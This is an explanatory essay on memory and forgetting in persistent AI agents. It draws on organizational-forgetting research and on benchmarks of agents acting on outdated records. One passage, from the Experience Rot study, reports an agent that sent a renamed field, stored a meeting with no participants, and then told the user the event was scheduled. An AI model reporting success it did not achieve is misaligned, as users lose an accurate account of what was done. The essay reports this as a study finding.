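# Should persistent AI agents forget, and what institutional forgetting protects

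## What do memory and forgetting mean for an AI agent and for an organization?

A persistent agent is an AI agent whose behavior depends on records it keeps from earlier tasks or sessions. These records include preferences, past results and rules of thumb, and because storage is cheap, the agent can keep nearly all of them. Human organizations have never been able to do this. People leave, files go missing, and after some years nobody can say why a rule exists. Whether agents should also lose information on purpose depends a good deal on what counts as losing it.

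An invented case helps distinguish the terms. Three years ago, a manufacturer put an AI agent in charge of routine purchasing. In the agent's fourth month, a supplier shipped 400 faulty valves. The manufacturer withheld payment, and the agent added a note not to order from that supplier. Within the year, the two firms settled, and the supplier cancelled the bill and repaired its production line. The settlement letter went into a legal department folder that the agent does not read, and the buyer who handled the dispute has since retired. The agent still rejects every quote from the supplier, even when it is the cheapest.

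### Where an agent keeps its memory

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, sets three conditions for a persistent agent. The agent must keep the same identity from session to session, own durable records that it can change, and use those records when it acts later. An agent that runs once a week and reads its old notes qualifies. Running continuously is not enough if the agent clears its memory after every request.

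Consumers have such agents too. On 8 September 2026 Meta introduced Muse, a personal agent that works across the apps a person uses daily and, in Meta's description, learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to the user (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). In October TIME reported, based on internal instructions, that Muse maps its users and their contacts, some of whom do not use Muse (*Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You*, 2026). On 2 December OpenAI extended its own assistants, called dots, to the Plus plan worldwide and switched them on by default for Enterprise customers (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, treats the move as part of a contest with Meta.

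An agent built on a language model can hold information in the model's parameters, its context window and an external store (*AI Meets Brain*, 2025).

The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, usually billions of them. If the manufacturer had fine-tuned its model on the purchasing logs, some aversion to the supplier could have spread across the weights, where no one could locate it. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates memory in the parameters as the hardest to audit and delete, and memory in external stores as the easiest.

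The context window is the text a model can take in at once: its instructions, the quote under discussion, and whatever else the software puts there. Its contents disappear when the call ends. Windows have grown much larger, but *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that pasting everything into one does not replace a memory store, because a longer window still provides no storage between sessions and no way to delete a record or control who sees it.

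The memory store consists of files or databases outside the model. The line about the supplier sits there.

For Ding and colleagues, persistent state includes permissions, credentials, unfinished tasks and the conditions that trigger an action, as well as notes. They want every outside effect of an agent's work to remain traceable to the records behind it. Suppose the purchasing agent also set the supplier's status to "blocked" in the company's accounting software. Few people would call that entry a memory, but it stops an order just as a note would, and changing or deleting the agent's notes will not remove it.

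### One turn of the cycle

A new quote arrives from the supplier. The agent's software turns it into a search query, looks through the store, and finds the three-year-old line. It places the line in the context window beside the quote. The model reads both and rejects the offer. Then the software writes the outcome back to the store, or revises what it finds there. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) condenses the reading half of this cycle into one expression:

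yₜ ~ f_θ( φ(oₜ, sₜ) ⊕ ψ(Mₜ; qₜ) )

Here oₜ is what the agent observes at step t (the quote), sₜ is any other working state, and φ turns the two into input for the model. Mₜ is the content of the store, qₜ is the query, and ψ is the search that selects records. The sign ⊕ joins the two pieces of text, and the model f, with weights θ, produces the output yₜ. The weights have no time index because they don't change after the first day, so everything the agent has learned since then is in M.

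The company can therefore change the agent's behavior by changing what the search returns, without changing the model. A record that the search never returns doesn't affect any purchase, however long it stays on the disk.

Researchers have studied some stages of this cycle more than others. Ding and colleagues divide it into ten stages and count how many of the 435 works in their corpus touch on each one. Retrieval appears in 269 works and writing in 200, while forgetting appears in 66 and rollback (repairing decisions caused by a bad record) in 27. They present the corpus as a map of the field rather than a census, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to sampling.

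### Trajectories and lessons

A trajectory is a record of what an agent saw and did in one task, including the outcome. For the faulty valves, it would contain the order, the inspection report, the emails and the withheld payment. A lesson is a rule, summary or skill that the agent infers from trajectories and stores for reuse. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) makes the same distinction between cases, which record particular outcomes, and insights, which describe patterns across them.

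"Do not order from this supplier" has the form of a lesson, but it rests on a single case and so doesn't show a pattern. It has also lost the date, the batch number and the fact that the dispute was still open when the agent wrote it. Ding and colleagues regard this loss as typical, because the usual methods of condensing records drop their provenance (where a memory came from, when, and through what steps it took its present form), which a reader needs once somebody challenges the result.

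Lessons can also affect more tasks than trajectories do. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) explains that ExpeL, a method from 2024, retrieves past trajectories by their similarity to the current task but gives the model all of its insights every time. A bad insight is therefore included in every task until the model votes its score down to zero.

Condensing experience into lessons doesn't clearly help an agent. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared several lesson-writing methods with a plain store of raw trajectories in three simulated environments, including an online shop, and found the raw store competitive. But that test put every stored entry in the context window, and three years of purchasing records would not fit. An agent that runs for years probably needs some lessons, and has to accept that they leave things out.

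### Seven ways to forget

The table lists forms of forgetting from weakest to strongest, with unlearning last because it acts on the model's weights, not the store. A derived copy is anything that is computed from a record and still carries its content, such as a summary, a cache entry or an embedding (a list of numbers that lets software search by meaning).

| Form | What the operator does | What remains of the supplier record |
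|---|---|---|
| Decay | Lowers a record's weight in retrieval as it ages or goes unused | All of it; a query that names the supplier may still bring it up |
| Revocation | Takes a contradicted record out of use and archives it | The line and the reason for withdrawing it, outside the agent's ordinary searches |
| Sealing | Keeps a record but restricts who may consult it, and for what purpose | All of it, open perhaps to an auditor and closed to the purchasing agent |
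| Expiry | Removes a record at a date set in advance | Possibly a summary or embedding made from it |
| Erasure | Removes a record and its derived copies so that nobody can recover them | Nothing in the store; the "blocked" status in the accounting software |
| Full reset | Empties the whole store | The "blocked" status and anything in the weights; the agent's notes on every other supplier go too |
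| Unlearning | Changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training | The line in the store, untouched |

The literature usually handles forgetting through decay, which suits this case badly. The supplier sends a quote every few weeks, and each quote triggers a search on its name that counts as use, so decay by disuse would never remove the record. Decay by age might, if the system takes age into account. The system in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* doesn't, because it ranks memories by importance and relevance and has no term for recency.

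Decay and expiry also share the weakness of removing records based on elapsed time, whether or not they are still true, so they would also discard a sound warning about a firm that still ships bad valves. Revocation removes a record because it has been contradicted, but this works only if the agent learns of the contradiction, and the settlement letter is in a folder the agent never opens.

Expiry and erasure differ in what happens to copies of the information. Suppose the agent once compiled a quarterly summary that listed the supplier among firms in dispute. Deleting the original line leaves the summary in place, and the next search may return that instead. Ding and colleagues find that deletion commonly edits one index and leaves the summaries and embeddings intact.

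A full reset deletes the copies inside the store, along with everything useful in it. Deleting a row has no equivalent in the model's weights. None of the works on parameter-based memory that Ding and colleagues reviewed offers a way to trace a behavior to the update that produced it and then reverse only that update.

Someone could also fix the problem without making the agent forget anything, by adding the settlement and its date to the record. On this view, the problem is that the agent's memory is incomplete.

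### Where an organization keeps its memory

Management scholars had a theory of organizational memory decades before persistent agents. James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson (1991), in an article titled *Organizational Memory*, define it as stored information about an organization's history that can bear on its present decisions. No central archive holds it. Walsh and Ungson locate it in five places inside the organization, and the manufacturer's quarrel could have left a trace in each:

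- individuals: what the buyer recalled;
- culture: a habit in the department of groaning at the supplier's name;
- transformations, meaning procedures: a rule that orders from disputed vendors need a second signature;
- structures, meaning roles: the post of quality officer, which management created after the faulty batch;
- ecology, meaning the physical workplace: an inspection bench at the loading dock.

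More traces remain outside the organization, in the supplier's files and with former employees. Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories*, a summary of the theory, describes two ways people retrieve all this. Retrieval is automatic when a clerk collects the second signature without thinking about it, and controlled when someone looks up the file.

An organization can lose what is held in one of these places and keep what is held in another. After the buyer retires, the signature rule stays, though nobody can explain the reason for it. Files can also survive and still be useless. *In Praise of Organizational Forgetting* (Easterby-Smith and Lyles, 2011) describes a storage room at the glassmaker Pilkington where each box of old records had a barcode identifying the person who deposited it, but nobody had recorded what the boxes contained. To find anything, a searcher had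 to guess which former colleague would have kept it.

*Remembrance of Things Past?* (Martin de Holan and Phillips, 2004) built a typology of organizational forgetting from case studies of international business alliances. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, which the two wrote with Thomas Lawrence for MIT Sloan Management Review, presents it as a grid that separates accidental from intentional forgetting and entrenched from new knowledge. A company suffers memory decay when the only buyer who understood the valve market retires, and a failure to capture when the news of a settlement never gets into the files. Managers who scrap an old blacklist because it drives up prices are unlearning, and managers who refuse to take over a partner's careless inspection routine are avoiding a bad habit. By this scheme, the purchasing agent's trouble began with an accidental failure to capture, because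 the settlement was never recorded.

There is little evidence behind the deliberate half of the grid. In *Intentional Forgetting in Organizations*, Kluge and Gronau (2018) found 246 publications in a literature search and judged the concepts in them mostly theoretical and empirically untested. They also report that Howells and Scholderer checked the psychology experiments cited in the founding paper on organizational unlearning and found that these concern a different process, extinction. Howells and Scholderer see no evidence for a separate step that deletes old knowledge to make room for new.

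Kluge and Gronau describe forgetting as blocked recall. They argue that people stop recalling obsolete information rather than deleting it, and that an organization can get the same result by removing the cues that trigger an old routine. In an AI agent, decay, revocation and sealing also block recall without deleting what is stored. Erasure does delete it, and has no close counterpart in human memory.

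### When a memory store takes over from people

A company needs handover notes and exit interviews to keep what a buyer knows, but it has to make an effort to remove what an agent has stored. Human recall also adjusts without any instruction. Kluge and Gronau describe a memory system that in effect treats items it seldom needs as unlikely to be needed again. The buyer's anger would have cooled, the details would have blurred, and a colleague would have mentioned that the lawyers had settled. The agent gets no such informal updates. Its search returns the same sentence word for word after three years, and Ding and colleagues warn that an old summary can override fresh evidence merely because it matches the query better.

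In other respects the store is easier to correct than a person. An auditor can open it, read the line about the supplier and, if the agent kept provenance, trace it back to the 400 valves, which nobody can do with a buyer's grudge. One edit changes every later order, including those placed by any other agents that share the store. A searchable store also solves the Pilkington problem, because a query searches the contents of the boxes.

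It also makes some convenient kinds of forgetting harder. Easterby-Smith and Lyles, who generally favor forgetting, concede that it can help managers escape accountability, most often when a planned transfer moves them away from their mistakes. If one of the manufacturer's engineers had approved the wrong valve specification, the agent's trajectory would still contain the approval long after the engineer had changed posts.

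## What is gained by keeping everything?

Deleting the purchasing agent's note would have ended its refusals, and adding the settlement to its store probably would have too. But deletion would also have removed the store's only record that this supplier once shipped 400 bad valves, which a buyer would want to know before placing a large order.

### The argument for never deleting

An agent with a full record does not have to do the same work twice. If it found out in March why a customs form kept being rejected, it can look up the answer in April.

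The argument for keeping everything is stronger for rare events. Suppose a kind of invoice fraud occurs at random, on average once every five years. An agent whose records expire after two years has about a one-in-three chance of still having a record of an earlier case when the next one occurs. With ten years of records, the chance is 86%. (The formula is 1 − e^(−W/T), where W is how long records last and T is the average gap between events.) Decay by disuse would be especially bad here, because records of rare events go unused for longer than almost anything else in the store.

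Also, when the agent writes a record, nobody knows what it will later be worth. The batch number of the faulty valves looked like clutter until the supplier repaired its production line, when it became the only detail that could separate old stock from new. An investigator may one day need a record that the company would prefer to lose. Because deletion is final, keeping a record has what economists call option value, the worth of leaving a choice open. If p is the chance that a later task needs the record, V is what it would then be worth and c is the cost of keeping it, the operator should keep it whenever p × V is greater than c, so even a tiny p is enough if c is close to zero.

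For text, c is close to zero, at least for disk storage. A million reports of 2,000 words each take up about 12 gigabytes, less than most phones hold. An operator who keeps the trajectories can also have a better model draw new lessons from them in a few years, which is impossible if only the old lessons are kept.

### What memory adds to an agent's work

Anthropic's 2025 product announcement, *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, reports a 39% gain from using two features together. One is a memory tool that lets the model create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the agent reads these files when it needs them instead of loading everything at the start. The other, context editing, clears old tool calls and results from the context window as it fills up.

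The 39% is an improvement over a baseline with neither feature, on an internal set of multi-step search tasks. Context editing alone gave 29%. If the baseline agent had solved 40 tasks in 100, context editing would have raised that to about 52, and adding the memory tool would have raised it to about 56. Most of the gain came from clearing material out of the context, so the figure is weak evidence for long-term memory. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the agents carried any notes from one task to another, and it doesn't publish the baseline score, the number of tasks or a result for the memory tool alone.

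Context editing is not much of an argument for deletion. According to Anthropic's account for developers, it drops results that the agent can fetch again and keeps the record that the tool call happened. Those results can include a web page, but not what a supplier told the agent during a negotiation.

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested memory across sessions much more directly. They simulated jobs in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, with sessions arranged in series of four to six. In a support series, a customer might agree on a partial refund with the agent but tell it not to pay yet. In a later session, the customer asks for the agreed refund without naming the amount, and the agent can't look it up with any of its tools. The agent succeeds only if it makes the right change to the database during that later session. Mishra and Mishra added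 the timing requirement after early runs in which agents paid too soon and later sessions got credit for refunds that had already gone out.

Without memory, the agents failed every one of these dependent tasks in the main pilot, although they solved 83% to 100% of the tasks that needed no earlier fact. On the easiest dependent tasks, every type of memory raised the success rate by 55 to 100 percentage points. In a smaller check, the stronger models Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 also scored zero without memory. The dependent tasks were designed so that agents without memory would fail. The test therefore measures how much memory helps when a task depends on the past, but not how often real tasks do.

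The types of memory differed most when a fact had changed between sessions, for example when the customer renegotiated the refund. The costs in the table are for easy support tasks with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The success rates cover three models and all three kinds of job.

| Memory | What the agent receives | Cost per session | Success rate after a fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing from earlier sessions | $0.00046 | 0–0.05 |
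| Full replay | Every earlier transcript, in order | $0.00126 | 1.00 |
| Retrieval | The records most similar to the request | $0.00073 | 0.30–0.95 |
| Summary | A summary that a model rewrites after each session | $0.00095 | 0.80–1.00 |
| Fact store | The current value of each fact, with old values overwritten | $0.00066 | 0.70–1.00 |

Full replay is the purest form of complete memory, and it performed best. The agent could see which amount came last, so the older one did no harm.

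Full replay was also the most expensive, at 2.7 times the cost of having no memory. In customer support, the fact store bought about 4,800 extra successes per dollar, while full replay never exceeded 1,741 in any of the three jobs. At these prices an operator could ignore the difference, but the series were very short. If every session adds a transcript and the agent rereads them all, it has to read a thousand transcripts in the thousandth session, and the total bill grows with the square of the number of sessions. Replay's success rate also fell to 60% when a support task needed several facts at once, even though the transcripts contained all of them.

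An agent may not act on the right record even when it has that record in view. Mishra and Mishra counted 55 changed-fact sessions in which retrieval had put the latest value in front of gpt-4.1-mini. The agent ignored that value in 25 of them, a rate of 0.45. The true rate is probably a little lower, because a human check of 100 sessions found seven errors in the automatic scoring, all of which made the agent appear to ignore information when it hadn't. In the traces, old and new values often appeared side by side, and the agent took the old one, asked the user, or settled on something in between.

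Outdated records also did harm. When Mishra and Mishra planted them in the support agent's memory at a rate of 30%, the agent's success rate fell by 25 percentage points with a hybrid of fact store and retrieval. It fell by 20 points with the fact store alone, but that drop was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

One failure looks more like good judgment. Claude Opus 4.8, given full replay, completed only 75% of the changed-refund tasks. It quoted the remembered amounts correctly but declined to pay and asked for a supervisor, because the only evidence for the new figure was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claim. A fuller record that included the supervisor's approval might have settled the matter.

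### What forgetting has cost manufacturers

Companies get faster at making things as they make more of them, and economists have tried to measure how quickly that advantage fades. Their usual model treats experience as a stock:

Eₜ = δEₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

Here Eₜ is the company's experience in month t, qₜ₋₁ is what it produced the month before, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. A second equation relates the labor needed per unit to E. If δ is 1, the company forgets nothing, and a ship built four years ago adds as much to its experience as one built last month.

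Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced this model in a 1990 study of the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. They estimated a loss of 15% to 25% a month, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, kingcnut's blog post on a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to primary sources in the National Archives, allowed for changes in the mix of ships, and found much slower forgetting, which "may well be zero." Journalists repeat a figure of 3% to 6% a month for Thompson, as in *How economies forget* on FT中文网, the Financial Times's Chinese site.

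*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) studies the L-1011, an airliner of which Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984. The data suit the question because production varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. If production had been steady, fast learning with some forgetting would have looked the same as slower learning with none. By the 112th plane, Lockheed needed about a sixth of the labor the first had taken, but labor hours per plane then rose again. Neither a model without forgetting nor a strike in 1977 could explain the rise. Benkard's best estimate of δ, the share of experience retained from one period to the next, is 0.96.

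Monthly rates hide how far apart these estimates are. Compounded over twelve months without production, they come out as follows:

| Study | Product | Loss per month | Experience left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| Thompson, as usually cited | Liberty ships | 3–6% | 48–69% |
| Thompson, lowest reading | Liberty ships | 0% | 100% |
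| Benkard | L-1011 airliners | 4% | 61% |

For the same ships, then, the answers run from almost total loss to none.

The L-1011 result is also disputed. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a reanalysis by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. The three added parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft to the model. They included grounded aircraft because an airline with a grounded plane may demand parts from an unfinished one. With these factors included, forgetting played a much smaller role. But they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure, so their evidence is stronger for McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 than for the L-1011.

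Even a correct δ would overstate what an agent could save by keeping everything, because the model gives old experience less weight whether the company has lost it or no longer has much use for it. Perfect records of how to build last decade's product wouldn't help much with this decade's. This problem is fairly small for Lockheed, which changed its production process very little once the line was running.

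Where organizations do lose knowledge, most of the loss seems to come from people leaving. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) followed individual paramedics in Mississippi through ambulance runs for injured patients between 1991 and 2005. Turnover accounted for about twice as much of the ambulance companies' loss as the fading of skills among those who stayed. David and Brachet suggest that poor records may worsen both effects, because veterans can't use them to refresh their memories and newcomers can't learn from them. Benkard reports that under Lockheed's union contract, a single vacancy could move as many as ten workers into new posts, which multiplied the effect of each departure. An agent's memory store isn't subject to this kind of turnover. An operator can even replace the model and keep the store, although the new model may not interpret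 the old notes in the same way.

The best-documented loss of this kind concerns Fogbank, a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. In the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a submarine missile warhead, but no longer knew how to make it. According to a March 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, the agency had kept few records of how the material was made in the 1980s, and nearly all the people who understood the process had left. The problem delayed the refurbishment program by at least a year and cost $69 million.

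Los Alamos National Laboratory reported in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* the same year that engineers had rebuilt the old process and the product still came out wrong. The original raw material had contained an impurity that the finished product needed, and modern purification was removing it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so they would have had no reason to mention it in a handover note. Raw measurements of the feed material might have revealed it, but a tidy summary would have left them out. This is one of the strongest arguments for keeping trajectories as well as lessons, although an archive could only have helped if someone had taken those measurements.

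### Does better search make deletion unnecessary?

Most people who want to prune a memory store complain of clutter or cost. Good retrieval largely addresses both, because the agent reads only a few records, however many are stored. In Mishra and Mishra's support tasks, retrieval cost a little over half as much as replaying the full history, and the gap would widen as the history grew.

Outdated records are harder because a customer's old and new addresses are about equally similar to a request for "the customer's address", so a search by similarity can't reliably pick the right one. When Mishra and Mishra replaced a crude keyword search with a search by meaning, success on changed facts rose by 10 to 25 points. Retrieval still did far worse than full replay, however, and the share of correct values that the agent ignored fell only from 0.53 to 0.45. Retrieval was also erratic, with success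 rates of 45%, 90% and 75% in three runs of the same support test.

A defender of complete memory can reasonably reply that full replay deleted nothing and still handled every changed fact, because the order of events was clear. Dates, sources and a warning when two records conflict could give a search engine some of the same advantage, and Mishra and Mishra recommend work in that direction. The fact store overwrites the old address in the copy that the agent reads, but an operator could keep the old address in an archive and lose nothing. On this evidence, when a fact changes, there is reason to revoke the old record but little reason to destroy it.

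The reply works only if the newer record is in the store. The purchasing agent's store didn't have it, and a date on the note would only have given the agent a reason to check. A record that was wrong from the start is harder to catch, because it may have a proper date and source and no later entry to contradict it. Finding such an error requires checking outside the store, for example by calling the supplier, and better ranking can't replace that check.

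Search also can't deal with a record the company has no right to hold. Retrieval controls what the agent reads, but not what a thief could copy from the disk or what the operator would have to hand over to a court. Even if a search engine ranks a former customer's medical details last for every query, the company still has them.

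## When does an outdated memory do more harm than no memory?

If its memory were empty, the purchasing agent would compare this supplier's quote with the others and buy the supplier's valves whenever they were cheapest. But it would also lose the delivery times, part numbers and customs codes that it uses every day, which could cost far more than the missed bargains.

### The break-even condition

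*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off with three numbers. The probability that a search returns an outdated record is x, and the probability that the agent follows such a record when it gets one is y. The amount that still-current records add to the agent's success rate, compared with having no memory, is b.

The agent acts on outdated information in a share x × y of its tasks. It gets all of those wrong, because the right answer has changed since it wrote the record. If S is its success rate without memory, then in the simplest case

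success with memory = S + b − xy

and memory is worse than none once xy is greater than b.

Suppose x is 0.8, y is 0.5 and b is 0.2. Outdated records then lower the agent's success rate by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while current records raise it by only 0.2. An agent that solves 60% of its tasks without memory would solve only 40% with it. For memory to do no net harm, the operator would have to halve x to 0.4, halve y to 0.25, or double b to 0.4 by finding more useful records.

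The formula assumes that every outdated record the agent follows turns a success into a failure. If the agent would have failed half of those tasks anyway, the loss is only 0.2, and memory breaks even. Zhou and colleagues account for this with an extra factor for the damage per mistake. That factor can also be large, for example when an agent pays an invoice into a supplier's old bank account.

Whether an outdated memory does more harm than no memory depends heavily on b. In Mishra and Mishra's dependent tasks, agents always failed without memory, so an outdated record could not have made them do worse. Even when the refund had changed, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 75% of the time with retrieval and 100% with a summary or a fact store. But b is small when an agent can find the answer by itself, as the purchasing agent could by comparing prices.

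### How often agents find and follow old records

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) estimated x from real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. When a memory store kept every version of a fact and was searched by similarity, an outdated version came first for 53% of the 468 test questions. Agents usually read more than one result, and the top five included both an old and a current version 97% of the time. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) reports lower rates of harmful outdated material in the results from two other memory systems, 27% for Mem0 and 8% for FR-Graphiti.

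How often an agent follows an outdated memory depends heavily on what else it can see. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models tasks such as booking a meeting room, with an outdated note about which room to use. When the models had no other information, they followed the note 92% to 100% of the time. When the prompt also contained a current calendar entry, the smallest model followed the note 19% of the time and the three larger ones never did. But when the note looked newer than the calendar entry, the largest model followed it in up to 100% of cases. Even that model has only 8 billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's leading models.

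Dates can also help the operator. Murshed compared two stores that ranked the same record first for every question. One contained no old versions because they had been deleted, while the other still listed them further down. Without dates, the model Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly when the old versions were deleted and 32.7% when they were kept. GLM-4.6 scored 97.9% and 68.4%. When Murshed showed the year of each record, their scores with the full store rose to 98.3% and 95.7%.

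This is good evidence for keeping old records, as long as the dates are reliable. It doesn't help the purchasing agent, which has no newer record to compare with its note. For this supplier, x and y are both close to 1.

### Revoking a record that has stopped working

Zhou and colleagues also built a method, TEPA, that revokes contradicted records, and tested it in a simulation. An agent had to pick the right tool for each task, and a hidden rule determined which tool worked. The rule held steady, drifted slightly, reversed, and then returned, with 40 tasks in each phase. The table gives success rates during the reversal, averaged over 50 random seeds.

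| Memory | How it works | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only | Keeps every record in use | 0.210 |
| Last-write-wins | Overwrites a record when a newer success arrives for the same kind of task | 0.210 |
| None | Retrieves nothing | 0.309 |
| Reactive forgetting | Clears the memory after detecting a failure | 0.796 |
| Oracle reset | Clears the memory exactly when the rule changes, using information the other methods lack | 0.812 |
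| TEPA | Revokes individual records that new evidence contradicts | 0.950 |

The agent succeeded about a third less often with append-only memory than with no memory. The pattern was the same when it had to process real data files, where it scored 0.203 with append-only memory, 0.298 with no memory and 0.950 with TEPA.

TEPA's revocation rule has six steps:

1. File each piece of evidence under a key, which identifies the kind of task, together with a value, which is the tool that worked.
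2. Before a task, search only the active records with a matching key.
3. After the task, compare the new evidence with the active record. If the values agree, add one to the record's supports, s. If they differ, add one to its conflicts, f.
4. Estimate the probability that the record still holds as q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). Revoke the record if q is below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if its recent success rate is below 34% with at least three outcomes to go on.
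5. Move the revoked record to an archive that auditors can read and ordinary searches skip.
6. Propose a replacement once three pieces of evidence support the same new value, and activate it if its own q is at least 0.6. Three supports and no conflicts give a q of 0.8.

The check on recent outcomes lets the rule revoke a record quickly. For a record with ten supports and no conflicts, q would not fall below 0.3 until the 25th contradiction, when it reaches 11/37, but the recent success rate can trigger revocation after three outcomes. A score of 0.950 means two failures in 40 tasks, and most of TEPA's errors came just after the reversal.

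Last-write-wins did not adapt to the change in this simulation because it stored only successes. After the reversal, the agent followed the old record and failed, so it had nothing new to store, and the old record stayed in place for the next task. On MemoryAgentBench, which gives the agent each new fact explicitly, last-write-wins and TEPA both scored 0.890, while append-only memory scored 0.583. Overwriting works when somebody announces the change, as the customers did in Mishra and Mishra's refund tasks, but it can fail when the agent has to infer the change from its own mistakes.

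The purchasing agent's problem is even harder because it never orders from the supplier, so no outcome can contradict its note. TEPA would leave the note active forever. Somebody would have to place a trial order. *EvoBelief* (2026) tested a method that includes such trials, using the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 in a simple game. The key that opened a door changed without notice halfway through 40 episodes. When its attempts failed, the agent retired the old rule and ran new experiments, and its success rate returned to its earlier level. Without active experiments, the agent never gathered enough evidence to confirm the rules it needed.

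TEPA's results have major limitations. In the simulation, a fixed program made the choices, not a language model, and Zhou and colleagues supplied the rules for assigning keys. When they corrupted 20% of the keys, success after the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777. On a much longer version of MemoryAgentBench, TEPA scored 0, compared with 0.350 for append-only memory.

Revocation also seems to hurt performance slightly when the old rule is valid. TEPA outscored append-only memory by 74 points during the reversal, which alone would give it a lead of 18.5 points over all 160 tasks. Its actual lead was 16.7 points, so it must have scored about 2.4 points lower, on average, in the other three phases. One likely reason is that the old rule came back at the end, when the append-only agent was still using it.

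In another test with changing user preferences, an agent with no memory succeeded 83.7% of the time. Append-only memory scored 13.8% after the preferences reversed. A version of TEPA that tries out new records before using them scored 87.2% after the reversal, but over the whole test it did no better than having no memory. Because b was close to zero in this test, even careful memory management could barely improve results.

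### When experience replaces checking

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, ran a similar comparison with six language models. Each agent used a calendar, a task list or a mail program that changed without notice. In one case, an agent scheduled a meeting and listed the participants in a field named "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests". The agent's updated tool definition showed the new name, but the agent used "attendees" again. The service accepted the request but ignored the unknown field, so it stored a meeting with no participants. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the event.

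When the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning (for instance, whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest), agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with valid experience in 100%, and agents with outdated experience in 23%. At these rates, if a share p of an agent's tools has changed since it last used them, its success rate with memory is 100 − 77p percent. Memory therefore improves on having no experience only while p is below about 0.48.

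With complete documentation, memory can help much less, because the agents without experience already succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks. Outdated experience lowered the success rate to between 26% and 49%. Even with the figures most favorable to memory (88% without experience and 49% with outdated experience), memory stops being a net benefit once about a quarter of the tools have changed.

The damage came mostly from agents no longer searching the documentation before acting. When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience searched it first in every run, while those with experience did so in at most 6% of runs, whether or not the experience was still valid. Every past success raised y in the inequality, so longer experience made the damage worse. Success after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten.

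Telling the agents about the update raised success only from 46% to 50%. Placing an instruction to read the documentation right beside the request raised success to 99% when the documentation contained the answer, but only from 23% to 25% when it didn't. When the answer was missing, asking the agents to read back what the service had stored raised success to 69%, but this took more than three times as many model calls as a task with valid experience.

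Xu and colleagues also gave the agents tasks that depended on an earlier fact, such as who sat on a review panel. Agents without memory solved 3% to 10% of these. Agents with outdated experience scored 20 to 53 points lower than those with valid experience, but still did better than those with none. The services were small and artificial, each with a single change, so the percentages probably won't carry over to real software. The reversal from useful to harmful appeared for all four changes that Xu and colleagues tested with incomplete documentation.

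### Do models notice changes that nobody announces?

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one outdated without mentioning it. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. The model then has to respond to three kinds of prompt: a question about whether the user still cycles to work, a request that assumes they do, and an open request for a commuting plan.

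Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without extra memory software, got 55.2% right overall, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. When the two remarks concerned the same fact, such as the user's home city, Gemini recognized the change 92% of the time if asked directly. When a request assumed the old fact, it resisted only 30% of the time. For indirect changes like the broken leg, these figures were 69% and 14%. A model may therefore identify a record as outdated when asked, but still act on it when a user's request assumes it is true.

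Additional software has raised the scores. Chao and colleagues' own prototype, which reviews old records whenever new information arrives, reached 68.0%. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, reached 73.6% by having Claude Sonnet 5 draft an answer and then checking the draft against facts that had changed. That score is for the whole system, which still got about one question in four wrong.

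*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on working out a hidden decision rule by trying test cases, after which the rule changes without notice. On a scale from 0% for random choices to 100% for perfect ones, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67% and GPT-6 Sol 62%. They scored 64% and 48% on identifying what had changed. When the rule stayed the same, the average score across eight models was only 6.2 points higher, and GPT-6 Sol's score hardly changed, so much of the difficulty was in finding the rule in the first place.

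Neither benchmark compares outdated memory with an empty store, so neither measures when deletion would be better. Their scores do show that an operator can't yet count on an agent to notice every change by itself.

### How far back should the evidence go?

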